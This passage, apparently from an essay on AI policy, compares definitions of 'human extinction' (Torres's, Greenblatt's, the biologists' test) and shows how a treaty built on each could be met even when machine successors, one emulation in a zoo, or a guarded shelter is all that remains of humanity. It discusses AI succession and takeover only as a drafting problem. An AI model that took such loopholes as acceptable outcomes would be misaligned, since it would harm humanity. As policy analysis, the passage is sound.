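Definitions matter even more when they have legal force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that governments frame environmental laws in terms of species, so what biologists count as a species affects which animals the law protects. Suppose a treaty's only requirement was that AI developers prevent human extinction. If a court read "extinction" as Torres's final extinction, the developers could comply without leaving a single person alive, because their machines would be our successors. On Greenblatt's reading, one contented emulation in a zoo would be enough. Under the biologists' test, a few families in a guarded shelter would satisfy the treaty, while a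 free society of billions of emulations who had all chosen to upload would violate it. To rule out the zoo and the shelter, the drafters would have to specify how many people must be left, whether they must have living bodies, and who must govern them.
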